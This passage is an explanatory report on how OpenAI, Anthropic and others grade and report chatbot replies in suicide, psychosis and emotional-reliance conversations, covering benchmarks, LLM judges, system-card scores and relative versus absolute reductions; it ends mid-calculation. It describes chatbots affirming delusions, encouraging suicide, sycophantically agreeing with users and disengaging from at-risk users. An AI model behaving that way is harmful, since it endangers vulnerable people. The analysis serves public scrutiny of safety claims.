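# Verifying AI companies' claims about harmful mental-health responses

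## How a chatbot's replies about mental health are graded

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that a new version of ChatGPT's default model fell short of the company's own standards 65% to 80% less often in sensitive mental-health conversations. The announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), covered signs of psychosis or mania, talk of suicide or self-harm, and users' unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot.

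Two months earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had sued OpenAI over his suicide. Raine began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, came to confide in it, and died the following April (Tuquero, 2025). His parents say the chatbot became his "suicide coach". OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Raine showed risk factors long before he first used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In 2024, another parent had sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot Character.AI, over the death of their 14-year-old son. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusions even when they had no prior mental-health problems (Fortune, 2025).

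A California court has joined many of the lawsuits against OpenAI into one proceeding, which held 33 suits by December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newer plaintiffs include the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, and two people who developed psychosis over months of ChatGPT use, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). These are all allegations so far, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts come out in court. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety while its products did harm, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

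Lawsuits cannot show whether replies have improved overall, because they tend to involve the worst cases. ChatGPT also has so many users that there would still be many bad replies even if the rate fell sharply. (Tuquero calculated from OpenAI's estimates that about 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent to ChatGPT.) Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, has provided outside evidence of progress. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found leading models far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Most models were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. The size of the improvement is harder to establish because it depends on how it is measured.

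### The three areas

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually through delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. Mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood, often with very little sleep. The typical failure here is that the chatbot affirms a belief that has no basis. In some cases the chatbot becomes part of the delusion. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated delusions", which leaves open whether the chatbot caused them. Documented cases include people with earlier psychotic or mood disorders and people with no psychiatric history. Nobody yet has a good estimate of how common such cases are.

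The category of suicide and self-harm covers everything from a passing wish to be dead to planning and attempting suicide. It also includes self-injury without any wish to die, which clinicians regard as a separate behavior. A chatbot's failures range from supplying dangerous information to missing an indirect hint. Grading is difficult partly because a user's risk can change. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, point out that a person can move toward crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation.

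OpenAI counts emotional reliance as a concern when a user shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or their own well-being. Emotional reliance is probably the hardest area to judge from one reply, because a warm answer that is harmless in a first conversation may strengthen the attachment after many.

OpenAI's three areas overlap, and one user can show signs of more than one. They also omit some conditions, such as eating disorders, which have their own category in *DistressBench* (2026), a set of test conversations for crisis support.

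### How a rate is made

An *undesired response* is a reply that a grader judges to break the company's written standard for that kind of conversation. Getting from this definition to a percentage takes five steps, each involving choices that can change the result.

Someone first has to write the standard. OpenAI calls its version a *taxonomy*, a written guide to which conversations count as sensitive and which replies count as good or bad. Other companies have their own, and Saltz and Leibowicz list "what constitutes an appropriate AI response" among the points on which the industry has not agreed. The standard depends heavily on who writes it. For *DistressBench*, a language model (the kind of AI system that runs a chatbot) drafted 4,613 grading criteria, which licensed clinicians then reviewed. The clinicians left only 531 unchanged, reworded the other 88.5%, and added 1,731 of their own.

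The second step is to collect conversations. The most obvious source is *live traffic*, the conversations real users have with the deployed product. But relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Companies therefore also use a *challenge set*, test conversations they choose because models are likely to fail on them. The failure rate on a challenge set will normally be far higher than the rate in live traffic, so neither should be used as an estimate of the other.

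Testers can also generate conversations with a *simulated user*, a language model told to play a person in distress. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, uses 100 such characters, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk and 10 at no risk as a control group. The recommended test runs each character through two conversations of up to 30 turns. Early versions of the simulated users wrote tidy paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely, which real people in crisis rarely do. The team therefore instructed them to write more like their characters and to end the conversation when the chatbot stopped being useful.

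Next, the model replies, but the system being tested often differs from the product people use. Belli and colleagues connect to the model through its programming interface and grade only the text, so they give no credit for a pop-up with a helpline number or a handover to human staff. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs its suicide and self-harm tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives in the company's app. The app also has a separate classifier that can show a banner with crisis resources. Results from such tests apply only to the model, and the app may do better.

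The fourth step is the grade itself, which comes either from a clinician or from an *LLM judge*, a language model used to grade another model's replies. (LLM stands for large language model.) Graders usually work through small questions instead of giving one overall mark. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), two people separately answered seven yes/no questions about each of 64 replies to users with signs of psychosis, or 448 judgments apiece. The researchers then checked LLM judges against a consensus of the two. The judge in *VERA-MH* rates whole conversations on five points:

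- whether the chatbot detects possible risk
- whether it asks questions to confirm the risk
- whether it guides the user to human care
- whether its style is supportive
- whether it is open about the limits of AI and avoids fueling harmful behavior

The judge answers up to 35 questions. On each point, it checks for the most serious failures first. Once it finds a failure, it rates that point and moves to the next.

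Grading a whole conversation can give a different result from grading its replies one at a time. Belli and colleagues note that a reply that is safe in isolation can become harmful when the chatbot keeps repeating it while the risk goes unaddressed. In the dispute over Raine's death, OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals. If that count is right, a grader who checked each reply only for a referral would have passed many of them, even if the conversations as a whole were harmful to Raine.

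The last step is to divide the number of failures by a denominator, the number of replies or conversations that count. *VERA-MH* excludes a conversation from the denominator if the judge finds no suicide risk in it. It can also exclude a conversation on a single criterion. For example, if the chatbot notices a hint of risk and the user then denies any suicidal thoughts, the criterion on guidance to human care no longer applies. Suppose a test has 200 conversations, of which 30 fail and 50 involve no risk. The failure rate is 15% if all 200 count and 20% if only the 150 relevant ones do, even though the replies are the same. Either choice is defensible, but switching between them from one report to the next is not, because the switch alone could produce an apparent improvement or hide a real one.

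A claim of improvement needs two such rates. The *baseline rate* is the share of undesired responses before the change the company claims credit for. The *absolute reduction* is the baseline rate minus the new rate, in percentage points, and the *relative reduction* is that difference divided by the baseline rate. A fall from 20% to 5% is an absolute reduction of 15 points and a relative reduction of 75%. OpenAI's figures of 65% to 80% are relative reductions.

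### One reply, two standards

In an invented conversation, a woman has been writing to a chatbot for an hour, late at night. She has lost her job, has barely slept in four days, and has told nobody. Then she writes that her family would manage better without her. The chatbot answers that this sounds exhausting and that she has been carrying a lot alone. It suggests that she make some tea and try to rest, and offers to help her with a job application in the morning.

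A grader whose standard is "no harmful content" passes this reply, because it contains no encouragement or dangerous information and does not agree that her family would be better off. A grader whose standard requires a route to human help fails it, because the chatbot did not ask what she meant or mention a friend, a doctor or a crisis line. On the five points of *VERA-MH*, it would probably do well for its supportive style and badly for detecting risk, confirming it and guiding her to care. In a test of 100 replies like this one, the rate of undesired responses would be 0% under the first standard and 100% under the second.

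*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that the model it tested often failed to acknowledge the risk factors users expressed and tended to disengage from those users as the conversation went on.

OpenAI appears to mix the two standards in its documents. Its October announcement gave automated scores of 27% for the old model and 92% for the new one on difficult mental-health conversations, and described them as compliance with "desired behavior". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical document from the same day, reports scores of 0.273 and 0.926 for what look like the same tests, but says the graders check that the model did not produce output that company policy disallows. That is a lower standard than desired behavior, unless the policy treats a missing referral as disallowed output, and the addendum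 does not say whether it does.

Requiring replies to mention a crisis line would not settle how to grade them. A chatbot could meet that requirement by pasting in a phone number and refusing to continue, and Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis may itself be harmful. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children's online safety, takes almost the opposite view. He told Tuquero that naming a hotline while continuing the conversation does nothing to interrupt overdependence, and that companies should stop chatbots from engaging in such conversations at all. People holding these two views would grade the same reply differently, and better measurement cannot resolve their disagreement. A company can, however, publish its standard and count both harmful replies and needless refusals. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a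 guide for outside researchers, recommends that tests measure both.

### Clinical trials as a model

The five steps end in a grade for a reply. The *user outcome* is what happens to the person, such as a suicide attempt, a hospital admission, a change in symptoms, or contact with help. The grade is a *surrogate outcome*, the medical term for a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters.

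A company that reports fewer undesired responses is in much the same position as a drug maker that reports good results for its own drug: it holds the data, picks the measure and gains from a favorable answer. Medicine has worked on this problem for decades, and some of its remedies carry over. One is *pre-registration*, publishing the measure, sample and analysis before anyone knows the results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering comparison afterwards. Regulators can also inspect a trial's records. The counterpart for chatbots would be a *third-party audit*, in which an outside body with access the public lacks checks a company's claim. The analogy is imperfect. A trial usually tests one fixed treatment, while a chatbot can change from week to week, and its tests change too. For example, the same August 2025 model scored 0.507 on OpenAI's emotional-reliance test in October and 0.688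 in November. A trial also typically assigns patients at random to a treatment or a comparison group, whereas OpenAI's October claim compares a newer model with an older one and mentions no random assignment. Companies can do something closer to a trial. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports early results from A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product over the same period. Those tests were small, with wide error bars, and OpenAI reported only how often the model gave a bad reply, not how the users fared.

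## What companies report about their own models

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

In October 2025, OpenAI published nine results for its updated default model, using three kinds of evidence in each of three areas. The headline range of 65% to 80% comes only from live traffic.

| Area | Live traffic: undesired responses | Clinicians' grades: undesired responses, against GPT-4o | Automated tests: compliance, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 |
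|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | down 65% | down 39% (n=677) | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | down 65% | down 52% (n=630) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | down about 80% | down 42% (n=507) | 50% to 97% |

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. The last column, for the automated tests, counts good replies, while the other two count bad ones. Converted to the same measure, bad replies in the automated tests fell by about 89%, 61% and 94%. The reduction in bad replies for psychosis and mania is therefore 65%, 39% or 89%, depending on the column.

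The three estimates are not directly comparable because OpenAI's live-traffic and automated results compare the new model with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. The clinicians found the smallest gain in every row, even though GPT-4o is the older model. They may be stricter than LLM judges, or they may have seen different conversations. GPT-4o may also have handled some of these conversations better than the August GPT-5 did, in which case part of the October gain restored performance that the August model had lost. OpenAI's October documents contain no clinician grades for the August model and no automated scores for GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations apply.

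The clinicians' sample is also probably smaller than it looks, because n appears to count replies from all the models together. The three values of n add up to 1,814, and OpenAI says that clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones. If two models supplied half each, the 39% fall is based on about 340 replies per model. That is enough to detect a fall of this size if undesired responses were common, but perhaps not if they were rare, and OpenAI does not say how common they were.

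Even within the live-traffic column, the figures cover different things. The 65% for psychosis and mania applies to "challenging conversations" in recent traffic, while OpenAI puts no such limit on the 80% for emotional reliance. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI reports a 65% fall "as we have rolled out additional safeguards and the improved model". One of the safeguards in the announcement reroutes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so some of the fall may have come from a change in which model answered. Users would still benefit, but the 65% would not measure the new model's improvement alone.

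OpenAI gives no baseline rate, count of graded conversations or confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) for any of the three live figures. It calls them estimates and warns that, because the conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can have a significant impact on the numbers. It does not say how big that impact might be, so readers cannot apply the warning.

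OpenAI's system card addendum from the same day gives more precise scores and shows less improvement on suicide. It lists two self-harm tests. The score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 on the one labeled "intent" and from 0.805 to 0.890 on the one labeled "instructions". Neither matches the announcement's rise from 77% to 91%, which presumably comes from a third test. Failures fell by 47% and 44% on the addendum's two tests, compared with 61% on the announcement's. In the other two areas, the addendum and the announcement agree to within a percentage point.

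### The same models, scored again

About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and scored the August and October versions of GPT-5 again alongside it.

| Test | August GPT-5 to October GPT-5, as of October 2025 | The same two models, as of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 0.273 to 0.926 | 0.251 to 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 to 0.976 | 0.688 to 0.986 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 to 0.933 | 0.893 to 0.893 |
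| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 to 0.890 | 0.858 to 0.943 |

OpenAI's own tests showed large gains on psychosis and emotional reliance both times, which strongly supports its claim in those two areas. On self-harm, the subject of most public concern, the size of the gain depends on the test and on when OpenAI ran it. The gain on self-harm instructions held up, but the gain on self-harm intent disappeared.

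The November scores also depended heavily on the model. ChatGPT offered a slower version, GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons before it answers. It did better than the default model on both self-harm tests but scored only 0.466 on psychosis and mania, meaning that more than half of its replies to that challenge set failed, a month after the update to the default model. Its successor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, scored 0.684 on the same test.

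OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1's default version did slightly worse than the October model on psychosis and mania (0.883) and on emotional reliance (0.945). In early live tests, the company saw a slight improvement on psychosis and mania and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence, and no change on suicide and self-harm.

### Simulated conversations in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and it has since reported the results in its system cards. Each conversation changes with the model's replies, which is closer to real use than grading a single reply to a fixed transcript. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) defines the score as the share of the model's messages that do not violate safety policies.

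Scoring each reply separately is generous, because a 20-reply conversation with one dangerous reply still gets 95%. *VERA-MH* instead rates the conversation as a whole. The per-reply metric also covers only policy violations. The commentator thezvi made this point in *GPT 5.5* about the April card for GPT-5.5, and saw no improvement there on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, has scores for some of the same models as the May card. The self-harm results in simulated conversations are hard to reconcile:

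| Model | May 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.913 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | not yet released | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not yet released | 0.901 |

GPT-5.3 Instant's share of violating messages rose from 7.6% in the May card to 18.4% in the August card. The model did slightly better than GPT-5.5 Instant in May and slightly worse in August. On another self-harm test, which combines text with images, its failure rate rose even more, from 0.7% to 12.9%.

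OpenAI's general explanation is that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that its scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models. In August it therefore warned against comparing scores across cards. Comparisons within a card are much better, because OpenAI runs the old and new models on the same test. But someone who combined the most favorable scores from successive cards could present a long record of progress that no single test supports.

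In the August card, OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model for paying users, did significantly worse on self-harm than the June update it replaced. Its share of violating messages was 9.9%, against 3.3% for the June update. OpenAI released it anyway, and says it saw no increase in undesired responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance when it tried the model on live users. It promised to investigate the disparity.

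This has at least two possible explanations. The simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so they may provoke failures that real users rarely see. Or the live experiment may have been too small to detect a real increase, a limitation OpenAI acknowledged for its live tests of GPT-5.1. The company gave no rates or sample sizes from the live experiment for GPT-5.6, so its reassurance is hard to weigh against the published decline.

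OpenAI says more about uncertainty than it did in October 2025. In the May card, it marks significant changes on its standard tests with an exact paired McNemar test, which compares two models on the same conversations and uses only the cases where one passes and the other fails. This is a sensible choice for a challenge set, but OpenAI still omits the number of conversations, which makes some results hard to interpret. In the August card, OpenAI reports its first scores for users under 18. The eating disorders score rose from 0.635 for the June update to 0.808 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI also says it observed no statistically significant differences. If that statement covers eating disorders, the test set must be small.

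In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. For self-harm, at least, Sol was an easier baseline than the June update because it had scored lower, so beating Sol does not show that Astra regained the June level. OpenAI also renamed the metric from "not_unsafe" to "safe", though the definition is almost the same. More usefully, it reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones.

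### Risk that emerges over a conversation

A request that looks harmless on its own can suggest a risk when read with what the user wrote earlier in the same conversation or in a previous one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) reports that the company trained ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs within a conversation and introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry such signs from one conversation to another. A separate model writes the notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

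OpenAI reports that safe responses "improved by 50%" in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others. It also reports that, across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, sample sizes or uncertainty intervals, and does not specify whether the improvements are relative increases or percentage points. If the safe-response rate began at 40%, an improvement of 50% could mean a rise to 60% or to 90%.

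Neither reading fits the company's earlier claim about long conversations. In October 2025 it reported over 95% reliability on a set of challenging long conversations, and a 95% rate cannot rise by 50%. The May tests must have been harder or measured something different. That may well be a good thing, since an easier test would miss indirect signs of risk, but it means the two results cannot be treated as a trend.

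OpenAI reports in the post that the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. It also tested whether the summaries made ordinary chats worse, and found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without them. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note about a user's past could lead ChatGPT to wrongly treat a later conversation as suspicious.

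### An absolute rate

OpenAI has shown that it can estimate an absolute rate of bad replies. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes taking a broadly representative sample of recent conversations, removing identifying details, and having the new model generate a new final reply to each. An automated system then labeled the new replies. In OpenAI's example, about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns would potentially violate OpenAI's harassment policy. The company expects the real rate to be lower because the estimate doesn't account for other safeguards.

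OpenAI calls the method experimental. The method's estimates for the previous model differed from that model's actual record in production, and OpenAI acknowledges that the bias is sometimes significant. Even so, readers can learn roughly how often a behavior occurs from an imperfect absolute rate with a stated bias, but not from "65% less often" alone. If OpenAI can estimate such a rate for harassment, rarity alone is not a reason to withhold the baseline rate for suicide or psychosis.

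### Anthropic, Google and others

Anthropic's main disclosure, from December 2025, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic gives no rate for live traffic at all, but for suicide and self-harm it reports the actual pass rates of old and new models on the same tests:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
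| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations that had already gone wrong | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The last test uses conversations that users shared through a feedback button. The replies in them came from older Claude models, some of which responded badly. The researchers give the model being tested the transcript as though it had written those replies itself, then see whether it can change course. Anthropic says the test measures whether Claude can recover, not how often it would go wrong from the start.

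Anthropic publishes failure rates for both Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, so anyone can calculate the relative reduction between them. It is 50% on single messages, 68% on longer conversations and 86% on recovery. A company that wanted an impressive headline could report only the last figure. Anthropic also reports how often its models refused harmless requests on these topics (at most 0.075%) and gives 95% confidence intervals for the longer conversations.

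Anthropic is less open about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It says that its newer models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, but its chart shows relative performance without absolute rates. It did, however, publish unfavorable results from a test that gave the models older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 only 16.5%. Anthropic attributes this partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It has also released Petri, a version of the audit tool behind its sycophancy scores, so that outsiders can run a similar comparison.

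Google's public account has focused more on features. The company's *An update on our mental health work*, from April 2026, describes a redesigned "Help is available" panel for its chatbot Gemini and a one-touch connection to crisis hotlines. Describing a feature does not show how often it appears when it should. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that the bioethicist Guadalupe Hayes-Mota wants proof that developers use clinically validated guidelines and asked who decides when the crisis message appears. It is unclear whether Google, Meta or Character.AI publishes rates comparable to those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

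The main disclosures with numbers compare as follows:

| Disclosure | Metric | Denominator | Baseline | Uncertainty | Comparability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, live traffic, October 2025 | Relative fall in undesired responses | Unclear | No rate | No interval | OpenAI warns that later figures may differ in method |
| OpenAI, simulated users, May and August 2026 | Share of messages that violate no policy | The model's messages in the test | Earlier models' scores | Some significance results, no sample sizes | Within one card only |
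| OpenAI, resampled traffic, April 2026 | Estimated share of turns that violate policy | All conversation turns | Previous model | Warning about bias | A snapshot of one period |
| OpenAI, emerging risk, May 2026 | "Improvement" in safe responses | Unclear | No rate | No interval or sample size | Unclear |
| Anthropic, suicide and self-harm, December 2025 | Share of appropriate responses | Test messages or scenarios | Opus 4.1 on the same tests | Intervals for longer conversations | Anthropic plans to keep revising its tests |

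No row allows a comparison between the two companies, because Anthropic counts a reply as a pass if it was appropriate, whereas OpenAI, in its system cards, counts a reply as a pass if it broke no policy. Claude's 86% on longer conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.1% on self-harm therefore do not show which chatbot is safer.

### The critics and the companies' replies

A week after OpenAI's October announcement, three former US federal regulators, Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, published a critique through Georgetown Law (2025). They object that OpenAI neither explained in detail how it identified problematic exchanges nor committed to regular updates. They ask why it left out conditions such as substance abuse, and question how independent its clinicians are, especially if their advice conflicts with making money. They argue that occasional blog posts with "single snapshots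 based on self-selected metrics" are not enough, and that the public needs consistent measures over time.

Some of this criticism is too strong. OpenAI did explain that it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental-health emergencies with intense symptoms. It also says that some of the clinicians wrote ideal responses, contrary to the critics' suspicion that they only evaluated the finished model. The system cards have since provided fairly regular updates, though not of the live-traffic figures.

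The critics' central complaint has held up better, because the change in self-harm scores between May and August 2026 is the kind of break in the record they feared. Their question about independence also remains open. OpenAI calls the clinicians who graded the replies independent, but it built the network they belong to and does not say whether they knew which model wrote each reply.

*About Chatbot Psychosis*, by Irina Raicu, quotes an earlier post by Steven Adler, who led safety research and products at OpenAI until late 2024. Adler called for more disclosure but warned about relying on what AI companies choose to disclose, since "they will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company."

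OpenAI's record since then supports Adler in part. The company has published unfavorable results, including a statistically significant one about a model it released the same day. But it has tended to put them in system cards, which few users read, and to put large relative gains in its announcements. In May 2026 it published a system card and an announcement ten days apart. The system card showed GPT-5.5 Instant roughly level with its predecessor on self-harm, while the announcement reported improvements of 39% and 50%. Both can be true, because the announcement concerned new safety updates and different tests, but someone who read only the announcement would get a much more favorable impression.

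The companies' public replies have mostly addressed outside test results. When Transluce published its simulations in August 2026, OpenAI told Axios that they showed "encouraging progress" and that it had more work underway with clinicians and researchers. Anthropic said that such reports help show where its safeguards hold up and where they can improve, and pointed to its investment in training and crisis classifiers. OpenAI's position on changing its measures is still the one in its October announcement, which said that its tools will evolve and that the figures remain useful for tracking its direction and progress. This is a reasonable defense of revising a test, but it does not explain why OpenAI published the live-traffic figures without baseline rates.

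## Relative and absolute reductions in harmful replies

A relative reduction without a baseline rate does not tell readers how many bad replies there were to begin with, or how many the change prevented. If p₀ is the baseline rate of undesired responses and p₁ is the new rate, there are three common ways to express the same change:

- relative reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀
- absolute reduction = p₀ − p₁
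- conversations per undesired response avoided = 1 / (p₀ − p₁)

The last formula assumes one graded reply per conversation. It corresponds to medicine's "number needed to treat", the number of patients who must take a drug for one more to benefit. Cochrane's review *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* gives the example of a drug that lowers the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%, so 20 patients must take it to prevent one fracture.

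Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) point out in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that a relative change also depends on whether one counts failures or successes. When compliance on OpenAI's automated suicide test rose from 77% to 91%, undesired responses fell by 61% but compliant responses rose by only 18%. The absolute change is 14 points either way. When the score on psychosis and mania dropped from 0.944 to 0.883 with GPT-5.1, it fell by only about 6%, but the share of failing responses doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%. A company could make its record look better by reporting improvements as relative falls in failures and declines as relative falls in the score.

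### What a missing baseline hides

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent to it each week. The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the total number of users that month at more than 800 million, which makes that share about 1.2 million people. Suppose each of them receives one graded reply a week, and undesired responses fall by the 65% that OpenAI reported. The two baselines below are invented because OpenAI has not published the real one.

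| | 10% baseline | 1% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| New rate | 3.5% | 0.35% |
| Undesired responses per week, before | 120,000 | 12,000 |
| Undesired responses per week, after | 42,000 | 4,200 |
| Absolute reduction | 6.5 points | 0.65 points |
| Conversations per undesired response avoided | about 15 | about 154 |

The 65% claim is true in both columns, but the column with the higher baseline still has ten times as many bad replies after the improvement. Someone deciding whether the product is now safe enough needs to know which column is closer to the truth.

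Both kinds of reduction also leave out user growth. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put the number above one billion by September. If the 0.15% and the 3.5% stayed the same, growth to a billion users would raise the number of undesired responses from 42,000 a week to 52,500. The rate would still be the fairer measure of the model, which would not have become worse, but the count matters more to anyone who wants to know how much harm the product may be doing.

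### How people read relative figures

A Cochrane review of medical research covered 35 studies, with 83 comparisons, of how people react to these formats. On average, people thought a benefit was larger when it was presented as a relative reduction rather than an absolute one, and they were more willing to adopt the treatment. Health professionals were no less susceptible than consumers. None of the studies involved policy makers, and none measured what people went on to do.

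People can judge the same result very differently depending on whether they see the relative or the absolute reduction. In one trial, 94% of doctors agreed that a new drug was effective when they saw the relative reduction in deaths, but only 68% agreed when they saw the same benefit as an absolute reduction of 2 percentage points. *Words or numbers?*, a review of how to communicate side effects, describes a well-known case outside the laboratory. In 1995, news reports and letters to doctors in the UK warned that newer contraceptive pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions. The absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points, or about one extra clot for every 7,000 women.

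Most people hear about claims like OpenAI's in the news. For *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) worked with the BBC in 2019 to publish two versions of a real news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version gave a 50% lower risk for people who ate more mushrooms, and the other gave a fall from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. Among the 1,093 readers in the analysis, those who saw only the 50% figure had to estimate the actual risks, and their estimates of the higher risk (19 in 100) were off by an average of 16 percentage points. Readers of the other version, who only had to remember the numbers, were off by an average of 6.

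The median guesses from the 50% group were nearly right, at 17 and 9 in 100, so these readers were not misled as a group. Farmer and colleagues put this down to individual errors canceling out, and warn that the errors may not cancel out for rarer or more obscure risks. A chatbot's failure rate in conversations with suicidal users is a very obscure risk, and few readers have any experience that would help them guess whether it is 10% or 0.1%.

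Publishing the baseline would help, but many people would still misjudge the absolute reduction. In *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) described a hypothetical treatment for gum disease to 101 Brazilian dentists. They told all of them that 4% of untreated patients would lose several teeth. Antibiotics halved this risk, so they helped 2 patients in 100. Among dentists who saw the benefit as a relative reduction, 69% greatly overestimated it, and their most common answer was that 50 patients in 100 would benefit. Of those who saw absolute numbers, 45% also greatly overestimated it, often because they counted every patient who kept their teeth as a treatment success.

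For a chatbot, the clearest option is probably to give both rates in full, such as "from 100 to 35 in every 1,000 replies". The number needed to treat is probably not a good alternative, since *Evidence-based risk communication*, a systematic review, found that it can worsen patients' understanding.

### Replies and users

OpenAI's figures are per reply, but one person can receive many replies. Suppose each at-risk user gets 50 relevant replies, and each reply independently has the same chance p of failing. The chance that a user gets at least one failing reply is then 1 − (1 − p)^50. If p falls by 65%, from 5% to 1.75%, the share of users who get at least one failing reply falls by only about 36%, from 92% to 59%.

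Fifty replies is a lot for one week. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT handles about 18 billion messages a week. That makes 9 million such messages, or roughly 7 to 8 for each of the 1.2 million users, though the estimate for users counts only explicit signs. If each user received eight replies, the share who got at least one failed reply would fall from 34% to 13%, a cut of 61%. The gap between the two ways of counting therefore matters most over long periods and for people who often confide in the chatbot, as Adam Raine did.

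Replies in real conversations are not independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimates failure rates by giving a model the same prompt many times, and treats independence as a practical approximation. The approximation is worse within a conversation, because the model reads its earlier replies before it writes the next one. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 rarely corrected course in conversations that may already have turned sycophantic, which suggests that one bad reply often leads to another.

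When failures cluster among particular users, fewer users receive a failed reply. In the extreme case, either all of a user's replies fail or none do. The share of affected users would then drop from 5% to 1.75%, the full 65% reduction.

Between the extremes, the result depends on what the update fixes. Suppose all the failures happen to 10% of users, and half of the replies to these users fail, so the overall rate is still 5%. One update might cut these users' failure rate from 50% to 17.5%. With 50 replies each, practically all of them would still get at least one bad reply, so the share of affected users would stay at 10%, although each would get about 9 bad replies instead of 25. Another update might eliminate failures for 65% of these users and change nothing for the rest, which would cut the share of affected users to 3.5%. Both updates would reduce the failure rate per reply from 5%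 to 1.75%, so a company would have to count affected users as well as failed replies to tell the updates apart.

### The missing uncertainty

OpenAI reported no interval for the clinicians' finding that its October model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o on psychosis and mania. One can be calculated under two assumptions that OpenAI has not confirmed. The first is that the graded responses were split evenly, with 338 from each model. The second is that 40% of GPT-4o's responses were undesired, which would put the October model's rate at 24.4%.

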